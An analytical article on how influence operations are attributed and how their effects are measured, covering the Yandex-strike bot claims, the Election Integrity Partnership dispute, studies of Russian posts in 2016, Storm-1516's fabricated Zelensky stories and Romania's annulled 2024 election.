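In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six networks targeting the US midterm elections. Twitter had connected three of the networks to China and three to Iran. Within a week, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab published an analysis of the accounts' behaviour, the limits of Twitter's attribution and the posts' generally small reach.

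### The claim that drone strikes silenced Russian bots

People can also attribute accounts by checking what happens when their supposed source stops working. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. X users soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting in communities supporting Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six posts making this claim drew 6.3 million views.

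The most popular evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that most of this traffic comes from Yandex's search crawler, software that visits web pages to index them. When Yandex goes offline, the crawler stops. The chart does not count social media accounts, and one widely shared version just added Reform UK's logo.

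Graphika, a company that maps online communities, compared activity before and after the strikes:

| AfD-related communities | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4.0% |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1.4% |

In the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a 4% fall was not unusual. None of the communities named in the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

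A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a different chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then 56%. The chart named neither a platform nor a source. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated the claim the next day.

Graphika's figures are strong evidence against a mass silence, but they do not rule out Russian-run accounts in these communities. Operators could work from ordinary phones or rent servers elsewhere, and their accounts would then stay active during a Yandex outage. A few accounts could also disappear without noticeably changing the total. The viral argument assumed that the alleged accounts ran on Yandex's machines, which nobody had established.

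### A network that promoted American interests

Western governments use covert accounts too. In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping networks that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and criticised Russia, China and Iran. *Unheard Voice*, a joint report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined the accounts. The operators used invented personas, some with computer-generated faces, and fake independent news outlets, much as Russian operators do.

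The attribution became more specific over time. At first, Twitter named the United States and Britain as the countries of origin, and Meta named the United States. In November 2022, Meta said it had found links to people associated with the US military. DiResta now describes the operation as the work of contractors linked to the Pentagon.

An account network's country of origin does not show who employed the people running the accounts, and a connection to military personnel does not show who approved the invented news outlets. The same caution should apply when the accounts are Chinese or Russian.

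Critics accused the Stanford team of serving the US government. The team's published analysis of covert accounts linked to the US military shows that it was not simply protecting that government's operations, but doesn't address the separate charge that it helped suppress speech in the United States.

### Firms for hire

Hiring a firm puts at least one organisation between the client and the accounts. Suppose a ministry pays a public relations company, which hires a local consultant, who pays 20 influencers. An influencer who confesses can name only the consultant. If the consultant also works for a mining company and an opposition party, investigators who connect the accounts to the consultant still won't know which client paid for a particular post.

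YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026) describes a market in which consultancies, influencers and contractors sell access to audiences. It cites a March 2024 survey by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies that counted 189 disinformation campaigns in 39 countries. Foreign states sponsored nearly 60% of the campaigns, and Russia sponsored 80 of them, or 42% of the total.

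These percentages are less certain than the count makes them appear, because identifying a sponsor requires evidence about the client as well as the posts. The survey covers only discovered campaigns, and if a firm hides its client well, its work may never be attributed to that client. The Africa Center is also part of the US Defense Department, so it is better placed to document Russian campaigns than American ones.

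Some operators leave clear evidence of their work but not of their employer. YAC News cites an Anthropic report on a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used AI to write anti-French radio stories and forge government documents. Another operator, in Kenya, produced fake grassroots posts in batches of exactly 50 before the 2027 election. The batches suggest organised production, but a politician who benefits from such posts did not necessarily order them. A supporter may have paid for them, or a consultant may have produced them to attract clients.

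The dispute over who promoted Călin Georgescu in Romania's 2024 presidential election involves the same difficulty of separating the beneficiary from the client.

### The American dispute over influence research

In the United States, the study of influence operations has become a political issue. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of such operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. In 2020 it also led the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), a group of four research organisations that tracked rumours about voting. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, sent tips to the partnership.

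Critics say the government used these researchers to suppress speech it could not lawfully suppress itself. Shellenberger (2023), a journalist who testified to Congress, said the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had created the EIP and was central to much of the censorship. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, published documents that she said showed a "government censorship-by-proxy operation" in which the Global Engagement Center was "heavily involved".

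The complaint has some factual basis. Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), an investigation with MIT Technology Review, reports that platforms removed posts and banned people during the pandemic, sometimes with encouragement from parts of the government. They sometimes went too far, as some technology executives have since argued. John Solomon, a conservative journalist who promoted the accusation, told the investigators that federally encouraged censorship "happened". Matt Taibbi, another journalist who promoted it, said the methods he found at Twitter had affected people on both the left and the right.

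The charge against the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) is also an attribution claim, and each part of it needs its own evidence. Contact with officials could show that the partnership had government help, but not that the government chose which posts to report or that platforms had to obey.

DiResta, who helped lead the EIP, answers Rogers in *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (2026). The partnership handled 639 relevant case files, or "tickets". The Global Engagement Center submitted 15, of which 13 named a foreign state outlet or proxy. The EIP raised nine of the 15 with platforms, and DiResta says that none contained a government request to censor anyone. A House committee released the tickets in 2023, so readers can check her description.

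She also reports what platforms did with all the web addresses that the partnership sent them:

| Platform response | Share of reported addresses |
|---|---|
| No detectable action | 65% |
| Added a label | 21% |
| Removed the content | 13% |
| Put a warning or obstacle in front of it | 1% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms simply followed orders. The reports may still have had some influence, because platforms acted on about a third of the reported addresses, but they might have taken some of those actions anyway. In one case, Facebook had labelled a post hours before the EIP reported it.

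Rogers's best example is a ticket about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees before the 2020 election. The official who submitted it wrote that, because Americans might be involved, "I am unable to investigate the tweets or videos further". Critics can reasonably ask why an office that deals with foreign activity passed the material to anyone else. DiResta replies that the official was looking for foreign amplification and had reported three days later that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had spread the claims.

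Rogers also cited nearly half a million tweets connected with the calls, but this was the EIP's later estimate of how many tweets had discussed the calls, not the number that the EIP reported or Twitter removed. As with X's 200,000 accounts, the large total drew attention away from the much smaller number relevant to the accusation.

The courts have not upheld the charge. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue. On 1 July 2026, a federal judge dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*, a suit directly against the EIP's researchers and institutions. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) quotes the opinion's finding that discovery had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that the defendants coerced platforms to censor the plaintiffs.

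DiResta was a defendant, so she is not a neutral witness, but the judge's finding damages the accusation. He had sided with the critics in the related case in 2023 and had since let these plaintiffs search for evidence. His ruling covers only two plaintiffs and does not settle when officials may properly send tips to researchers or platforms.

Congress voted to defund the Global Engagement Center at the end of 2024, and the State Department shut its smaller successor in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the closure as ending "government-sponsored censorship". James Rubin, a former head of the center, called the loss of these capabilities "unilateral disarmament". Stanford had already shut the Observatory, after what DiResta describes as a combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure.

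Rogers welcomed X's announcement about Chinese accounts as a move towards exposing propaganda. DiResta replied that platforms had long done this, and had often given outsiders the data to check their claims. On 26 August 2026, the day before the announcement, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate influence campaigns and map bot networks. The analyst may do much of the same technical work as a university team, but will have less freedom to publish findings that embarrass the department, because the analyst is employed to support it.

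## Measuring what an influence operation achieved

X's figure of 200,000 Chinese accounts measured how much an operator had built, which is different from what the accounts achieved. An influence operation can have five kinds of outcome, and each needs its own evidence:

| Outcome | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Output: the accounts, posts and stories the operator produces | Takedown datasets, lists of false claims |
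| Reach: the people who have the material on their screens | View counts, records of users' feeds |
| Uptake: real users who repeat or respond to it | Likes, replies and reposts from outside the network |
| A change in what people discuss | The share of posts or searches on a subject, before and after |
| A change in beliefs or votes | Repeated surveys of the same people, or experiments |

An operation's output is the easiest thing to count, but as DiResta puts it, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Maitland and Lee (2025) reported in *400 and Counting* that Russian influence operations had overtaken Russia's official state media as the largest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine in a database kept by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Such a database counts each story once, however many people saw it.

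Researchers use the word "impact" loosely. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks and finds that they use different terms for it, including "effect" and "effectiveness". SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that only a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, shows influence. That is the right standard for a claim about votes, but nobody can meet it during an election campaign, when newsrooms and platforms have to decide how seriously to take a fake video.

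### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a way to rank operations quickly by how far their material has travelled:

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream news media amplify it |
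| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The Breakout Scale covers the steps between an operation's output and its audience's beliefs. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, its advantage is that analysts do not have to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. An operation can therefore be placed in a high category without evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

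The category also depends on the furthest point an operation reached, however few people were involved. The Houston demonstrations that the Internet Research Agency advertised were a concrete action, so they would arguably put that operation in Category Six even if the crowds were tiny. A call for violence would put an operation in the same category even if nobody read it. This makes sense as a warning of danger, but not as a measure of success.

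The scale can also underrate patient operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but not those meant to build relationships. The paper's example is the commercial operator that used Claude to run more than 100 personas. A persona that spends a year becoming a trusted member of one online group would stay in Category One. The proposed replacement would also consider people's individual conversations with AI and how well an operation has joined a community.

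### Six networks before the 2022 midterms

The six networks that Twitter connected to China and Iran in October 2022 tweeted a great deal but got little response. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most popular tweet had 31,303 engagements. Real politicians, influencers and members of the public dominated the conversations the networks tried to join.

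The 84% figure may overstate the failure because the datasets include retweets, and Twitter credits likes on a retweet to the original post. The largest network had 1,872 accounts and wrote 44% of the tweets, but these were mostly about China and other foreign policy subjects, with only scattered comments on the midterms.

One of the smaller networks did much better. Its 16 accounts, which had technical links to Iran and Israel, posted 24,579 tweets and received about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. One persona, @AliciaSmith987, had more than 24,000 followers. Its most popular tweets praised Zelensky for rejecting asylum and joked about Trump, as many real Americans were doing at the time. The likes show that people accepted the persona, but they are poor evidence that it changed anyone's opinions.

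An operation that gets few likes can also succeed by persuading politicians, organisations or journalists that it is genuine. 10Votes81, a fake progressive campaign group with technical links to Iran, had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet got 612 engagements. Yet John Fetterman, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, thanked it for its support, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. Genuine organisations listed its logo among their partners, and a Washington television station quoted its tweet about a voting-rights event. The network had five accounts, but the television quotation alone might put it in Category Four.

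DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with stopping the networks before they gained significant reach. That may be true of the newer networks, but one of the Iranian networks had been active since 2020, so it might not have gained significant reach even with more time.

### Russian accounts and the 2016 vote

Researchers need data on people as well as posts to test whether an operation changed beliefs. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined the two for the 2016 US presidential election. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again in late October, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before election day by the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's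 later data releases to identify the Russian posts.

The study estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. Its totals imply that those 15 people had, on average, roughly 30,000 Russian posts each in their timelines over the period.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the operation mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

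Eady and colleagues then compared each person's exposure with how much their views changed between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's ideology, their positions on eight policy issues or how far apart they thought the candidates were.

A small study can miss a real effect, so the team also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. They ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 outcomes. The test could still have missed a change as large as the one from switching on X's algorithm in 2023, which moved an index of policy opinions by 0.12 standard deviations.

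Eady and colleagues' best estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. They compared their results with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, which was 0.77 points. The upper end of the interval is almost the same, but it measures a change in Trump's support rather than in his margin. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, which makes the upper limit less reassuring. However, only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If the operation affected nobody else, the largest increase in Trump's support within the interval would have changed the national margin by about 0.3 points (0.78 × 2 × 0.21).

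### What the 2016 study could miss

The study measured the posts available in people's timelines, because the researchers could not tell which ones people saw. It did not cover Facebook, Instagram or the release of hacked documents. The first survey was in April 2016, so its baseline would include any opinions the operation had already changed.

Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, either. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the influence of fixed traits, such as age or long-standing party loyalty, but not of other things that changed during the campaign. The results also depend heavily on a small number of highly exposed people, most of them committed Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence about how an undecided voter would have responded to thousands of Russian posts, although few such voters seem to have received that many.

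An earlier study by Christopher Bail and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes. It covered one month in late 2017, after Twitter had removed many of the Russian accounts, so the study of 2016 data is the stronger test.

Neither study could detect influence that spread beyond the people who received the original posts. For example, a false story might spread so widely that it shifts everyone's opinion by one point, and shifts the opinions of people who saw the original post by another tenth of a point. Comparing those people with everyone else would show only the extra tenth of a point.

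### Eleven invented stories about Zelensky

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) avoided that comparison by measuring the conversation as a whole. Agenda setting means influencing which subjects people pay attention to, whatever they conclude about them. The Clemson University researchers studied Storm-1516, the operation behind the video attacking James Talarico.

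Storm-1516 has been active in the West since 2023. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the group has links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and is believed to include former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory.

The influence operation Storm-1516 spreads invented stories through narrative laundering, which has three stages. The operators first place a story, for example in a video from an unknown account or on a website that imitates a news outlet. They then pass it through more credible intermediaries to hide its origin, which is called layering. In the last stage, integration, real users share the story without knowing where it came from. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of the operation's stories and found that paid influencers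 did most of the layering. It found no widespread use of bots.

Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 stories claiming that Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as a yacht, a French vineyard, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The stories suggested that the couple were spending Western aid on themselves. They were useful to the researchers because almost nobody had previously mentioned Zelensky and, for example, Cartier in the same post, and the jewellery story is hard to discuss without naming the brand.

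For each story, Warren and colleagues counted posts on X and calculated:

share = posts mentioning both Zelensky and the story's keywords ÷ all posts mentioning Zelensky

Patrick Warren explained in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the study mostly required counts of posts, not their text. This made it possible even though X has restricted researchers' access to data.

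The baseline was each story's average share in the four weeks before its release. The researchers subtracted it from the share in each of the next five weeks, using a regression to average the results across the 11 stories. They did the same for posts that implied Zelensky was corrupt and for Google searches:

| Period | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
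|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 points | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Fourth week | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Fifth week | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

The claim that the stories took up about 8% of the conversation comes from the 7.6-point increase. About 75,000 posts a day mentioned Zelensky, so 7.6% of an average week's posts would be roughly 40,000. The 7.6-point estimate is based on only 11 stories, and its error range is about 4 to 11 points. The keyword share was still significantly above the baseline in the second week, but not after that.

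The keyword result is good evidence of cause and effect, because thousands of people had no other obvious reason to start connecting Zelensky with Bugattis the week Storm-1516 released its Bugatti story. If anything, the count is too low, since it misses people who discussed a story in other words or languages.

### Checking for corruption talk and real users

The keyword count includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories, and the stories might have replaced other accusations of corruption without adding to the total. To test this, Warren and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelensky. The share implying corruption rose from about 10% to 17% in the first week, so the stories seem to have added to the accusations. Over the whole period, only 0.3% of posts debunked them.

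In a check against 299 posts that people had labelled, 87% of the posts the model marked as implying corruption did so, but it detected only 58% of all such posts. It processed only the text, without images or the rest of the conversation. The model's errors would distort the measured increase if it detected a claim about a yacht more easily than a vague insinuation, which seems quite possible.

The evidence that Storm-1516's stories caused the increase is also weaker here than for the keywords. People accuse Zelensky of corruption for many reasons, and the accusations sometimes surged when Storm-1516 had released nothing. If the operators timed their stories to coincide with debates over aid to Ukraine, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

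The Google data helps answer another objection, that bots wrote many of the posts. Google Trends gives relative scores instead of search counts, so the researchers divided each story's worldwide score by the score for Zelensky. The ratio rose by 5.3 points in the first week and stayed significantly above the baseline for two more weeks. People running bots built to post on X would have no obvious reason to make them search Google. The effect on X also did not shrink when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots.

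The searches are therefore good evidence that real people noticed the stories, but not that they believed them, because someone might search for "Zelensky yacht" to check whether the story is true.

### Whether the average is too high

The study covered 11 of the at least 65 known stories that Storm-1516 released in those 18 months, or 17% of its known output. Warren and colleagues chose them by subject, which protects against picking only the most successful ones. But researchers and fact-checkers, who make these stories known, are more likely to notice one that spreads. If the operation had also released 11 similar stories that disappeared unnoticed, the average effect would be about 3.8 points instead of 7.6.

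The average also gives every story equal weight, however busy the week was, so a story can have a high share because people were posting little else about Zelensky. Daily posts about him on X ranged from 15,000 to 570,000. A story that attracted 20,000 posts in a week would make up 19% of the conversation if every day had only 15,000 posts, but less than 4% in an average week.

The effect was much smaller over the whole period than in the first week. According to Warren and colleagues, the 11 stories increased the share of posts about corruption over 78 weeks by about 10% in relative terms, or about one percentage point.

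They also suggest that, if the other stories worked equally well, the campaign had a sustained influence over 7% to 10% of discussion of its targets. This seems too high as a long-term average for any one target. Storm-1516 released 21 known stories about Zelensky and his wife in 78 weeks. If each had the keyword effects in the table, they would have made up about 3% of the conversation about him over that period.

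### Whether a share of conversation is harm

Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, told Jackson and Hendrix that any marketing company would be proud of an 8% share of a conversation. But a company that pays for marketing eventually wants sales, and the equivalent for this operation would be reduced support for Ukraine.

Warren and colleagues argue that a change in what people discuss can matter even if nobody changes their mind. Earlier research on Twitter found that legislators tend to follow the subjects the public discusses, and respond especially to their own supporters. A politician who sees supporters talking about corruption in Ukraine could vote differently on aid.

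Their main example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, who linked to the yacht story and called aid to Ukraine a "corrupt money scheme". Her post brought the story to a large audience and would make it Category Five on Nimmo's scale. The post is weak evidence of a change in policy, because Greene had opposed aid to Ukraine before the story appeared.

Support for Ukraine has also fallen among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. That fits the theory, but also many others, such as the theory that voters follow their party's leaders. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to show the stories changed attitudes.

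Even if it changes no votes, a false accusation of theft can harm the person accused, and it takes up attention that people could have given to something true. The study provides much better evidence of these harms than of any effect on aid.

Warren and colleagues also conclude that fact-checking is a weak defence, because posts supporting the accusation outnumbered debunking posts by more than 27 to 1 even though fact-checkers examined nearly every story, often quickly. The ratio shows that few people posted corrections on X, but it does not measure whether corrections persuaded the people who read them, including those who found one through Google.

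### The 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 used much the same method before the November 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes what appears to be the Talarico case in more detail. An account created the previous month posted two fake videos on X, and 15 accounts that Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. Three accounts with large followings later published one of the videos in new posts, and other accounts reposted these in replies to politicians and journalists.

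By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. The use of bots differs slightly from what Viginum had found earlier, but the video attracted little attention until the large accounts joined in.

Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes other videos, in which deepfake celebrities urged people not to vote for Democrats. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates misused real people's names and photographs, and that this harmed those people whether or not the videos affected any votes.

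Linvill told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, thought the late posts were meant to affect turnout by provoking anger or fear. Both are informed judgements about the operators' aims. The available figures measure output and reach, so they cannot show whether the videos kept anyone from voting.

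Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described a "robust influence environment" but said there was no sign that foreign countries could interfere with the voting itself, or intended to. News reports often use "election interference" for both fake videos and changed vote counts, which are very different threats.

### How exaggeration can help the operators

An influence operation can benefit when people believe it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 campaign on social media may have had its largest effect this way. Many Americans came to doubt whether Trump had won legitimately, and the researchers think this distrust may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. They did not test this idea, but it could be true even if the Russian posts changed no votes.

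Exaggeration can also damage domestic debate. Belogolova and colleagues, whom Warren and colleagues quote, warn of a "conspiratorial outlook" in which people see dissenters as repeating the words of foreign spies. This happened to opponents of data centres in 2026, when prominent people attributed their views to China because of accounts with almost no audience. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) argues that government leaders who believe foreign propaganda easily controls people may become too pessimistic about the public.

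Operators also have a practical incentive to attract press coverage, because they can show a client an alarmed headline about their posts even if the posts got no likes. Coverage might even raise the operation's category on the Breakout Scale, which is one reason Nimmo wanted journalists to understand how propagandists could use them.

None of this is a reason to keep quiet about operations. X suspended two of the accounts that spread the Senate videos while researchers were publicly tracking them, and voters who know that a video is fake can take that into account. Warren and colleagues point out that telling an exaggeration from an accurate warning requires knowing what effect an operation had. Belogolova and colleagues themselves argue that playing down the threat, like exaggerating it, helps foreign propagandists.

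## Romania's annulled election and TikTok

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election two days before the run-off. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had unexpectedly won the first round after campaigning almost entirely online. Romania's intelligence services said a coordinated campaign on TikTok had promoted him, and suggested links to Russia.

Discussions of the case often combine four claims: that people coordinated accounts to promote Georgescu, that TikTok's ranking amplified the promotion, that Russia directed it, and that it decided the result. The evidence is good for coordination, weaker for amplification and Russian direction, and weakest for the effect on the result.

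### From the first round to the rerun

Georgescu entered the race in October 2024 and declared no campaign spending. Four weeks before the vote, he was polling below 1%, according to a report by the French agency Viginum quoted in Spotmedia's *France*. On 24 November he won nearly 23%, or more than 2 million votes. He was to face Elena Lasconi, a liberal, in the run-off.

The court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, after a partial recount. President Klaus Iohannis then released the intelligence documents, and the court annulled the whole election, as Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) recount in *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate*. The judges cited unequal opportunities for the candidates and violations of campaign finance rules. They did not estimate how many votes the TikTok campaign had changed.

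The electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, of the far-right party AUR, won the first round with almost 41% but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, who took 53.6% according to International IDEA. Simion also alleged outside influence and asked the court to annul the rerun, but the judges unanimously refused, according to JURIST's *Romania court rejects attempt to overturn election results*.

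### The main evidence

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence documents describing about 25,000 accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote | A sudden increase in support on TikTok, possibly coordinated | How many accounts were fake, and who ran them |
| TikTok's removal of 27,217 accounts with about 70,800 followers | A seller of fake engagement promoted Georgescu and AUR | Who paid the seller |
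| Payments from a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, to TikTok users | Undeclared money supported the promotion | Whether Georgescu's team arranged it, and whether it changed votes |
| Viginum's report of February 2025 | Georgescu's visibility grew in a way that fits manipulation of the ranking | How much of the growth came from manipulation |
| Records of an influencer campaign for the National Liberal Party (PNL) | A rival party's money paid for some posts that helped Georgescu | Who changed the campaign's hashtags |

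### Evidence of coordination

Romanian prosecutors describe two networks of TikTok accounts. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that one had more than 20,000 accounts and posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, or about 105 per account. Its operators used email addresses that began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov" and ended in five random characters. Thousands of people acting independently would not choose such addresses, so the pattern is strong evidence of a common operator.

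The other network consisted of the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence documents. The documents state that each account had its own IP address, supposedly to avoid detection. But 25,000 genuine supporters would also mostly have different IP addresses, so the separate addresses don't show whether the accounts were a hidden network or real supporters. The documents describe 797 accounts that dated from 2016 and were barely active until 11 November 2024. Their sudden activity is more suspicious, although they are a small part of the total.

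TikTok's removals are the best evidence of coordination, because the company can see login records and had little to gain from confirming the accusation. In December 2024 it removed a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and AUR, mostly through comments. The accounts averaged 2.6 followers. TikTok attributed the network to a "fake interaction provider", a business that sells likes, followers or comments. Such a business might not know its customer's real identity, so TikTok's attribution does not establish who hired it.

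The totals of 25,000 and 27,217 are similar but may not refer to the same accounts. TikTok described a network that mainly posted comments, which fits the prosecutors' other network at least as well.

In a submission to the European Commission on 7 December 2024, TikTok said it had neither found nor received evidence of 25,000 coordinated accounts "associated with Mr. Georgescu's campaign". The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report critical of European regulation, uses this statement to cast doubt on the intelligence services' account.

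TikTok's statement to the Commission is hard to reconcile with its removal of 27,217 accounts in the same month, unless it found the accounts after writing or was making a narrower claim. A network can promote a candidate without a link to the candidate's campaign, for example if a supporter pays for it. Although the statement is a good reason to doubt the intelligence figure, it is weak evidence that nobody coordinated accounts.

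Real supporters also coordinated through a Telegram channel, which gave volunteers videos to post and advice on getting around TikTok's checks. Such coordination is not necessarily deceptive, but according to the Romanian outlet G4 Media, volunteers also ran some of the TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu, and viewers might have mistaken those accounts for independent ones.

### Payments to influencers

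Peșchir used TikTok's gift system, in which viewers buy virtual gifts for livestreamers. TikTok keeps 50% to 70% of a gift's value, and the recipient can convert the rest into money. The system makes payments hard to trace, and TikTok does not treat gifts as payments for advertising.

According to the intelligence documents, Peșchir paid TikTok users $381,000. Prosecutors later counted about $879,500 in gifts to 265 people, plus smaller transfers through the payment app Revolut. Their figure covers March 2024 to January 2025, so it includes nearly two months after the annulment.

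Police arrested Peșchir in March 2025, and prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of bribing voters. They cited a conversation in which a man in Germany said he could gather at least 3,000 votes and asked for what was apparently 6,000 euros. Peșchir had told the man to support Georgescu only if he sincerely believed in him. The messages support the claim that money was paid, but a court still has to decide whether the gifts were bribes.

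Other influencers received offers from FA Agency, a South African firm that paid up to about €1,000 for sharing a video about Georgescu. Le Monde found that the agency was a front for the Polish branch of a gambling-marketing company, which was allegedly connected to a Ukrainian advertising agency.

Kensington Communication, a public relations agency, commissioned a campaign for the PNL through FameUp, a platform that connects advertisers with small influencers. About 130 influencers with a combined 8 million followers took part. Kensington says that it wanted to encourage people to vote, and that someone changed its hashtag from #echilibrusiseriozitate ("balance and seriousness") to #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and integrity") without its knowledge.

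Hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu then appeared under the influencers' posts. Kensington filed a criminal complaint against an unknown person. FameUp denies working for Georgescu or promoting any candidate. Someone may have deliberately redirected the campaign, or Georgescu's supporters may have noticed vague posts about a good president and added his name in the comments.

The House Judiciary Committee cites press reports that another Romanian party had paid for the alleged Russian campaign. That claim is too broad, because the evidence concerns only the influencers hired through FameUp and does not explain Peșchir's gifts or the 27,217 fake accounts.

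Websites linked to AUR also spent €46,000 on Facebook advertisements promoting Georgescu between 26 November and 2 December. This was after the first round, so the spending can't have helped him win it. The promotion as a whole may have been several operations with different organisers, some of whom might not have known about the others.

### Whether TikTok's ranking amplified Georgescu

TikTok's recommender system almost certainly gave Georgescu most of his audience on the platform. His account had about 20,000 followers at the start of November, but his videos gained 52 million views in the week beginning 18 November. In a survey for the campaign group Global Witness, 73% of TikTok users aged 18 to 35 said they had seen content about him often or very often.

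This does not show that TikTok treated Georgescu unusually, because any popular politician on the For You feed reaches many people who don't follow them. The survey also relied on people's memories of a candidate who had since become famous.

Viginum concluded that the campaign involved "coordinated manipulation of the recommendation algorithm" (Ernst, *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*). According to Viginum, the operators posted huge numbers of videos and comments containing particular hashtags and keywords, which led the algorithm to promote the candidate. They also secretly paid influencers, whose existing audiences further boosted the hashtags.

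Viginum reported that followers and views on Georgescu's account tripled between 10 and 24 November, and that #calingeorgescu received 73.2 million views in seven days. Both figures could reflect either manipulation or a surge of genuine interest just before the election. Viginum also cited TikTok's observation that accounts promoting Georgescu had not gained followers in the usual organic pattern. This is better evidence of manipulation, although fake followers could produce an unusual pattern without changing what real users saw.

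Hashtag views are a particularly poor test. The main hashtags associated with Georgescu had 1.4 billion views by the end of November and gained another 1.7 billion between 6 December and 27 January, after the court annulled the election. News about the annulment could easily explain the later views. His 540,000 followers at the end of November also include people who followed him after his surprise win.

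The best baseline for Viginum's claim is the same ranked feed without the fake engagement. If a video received 100,000 views and would have received 80,000 without fake comments and likes, the manipulation increased its views by 25%. TikTok could try to estimate this effect by rerunning its ranking on stored data without the fake accounts' activity. According to Šlerka, neither the court nor the intelligence services examined how the operation affected the algorithm.

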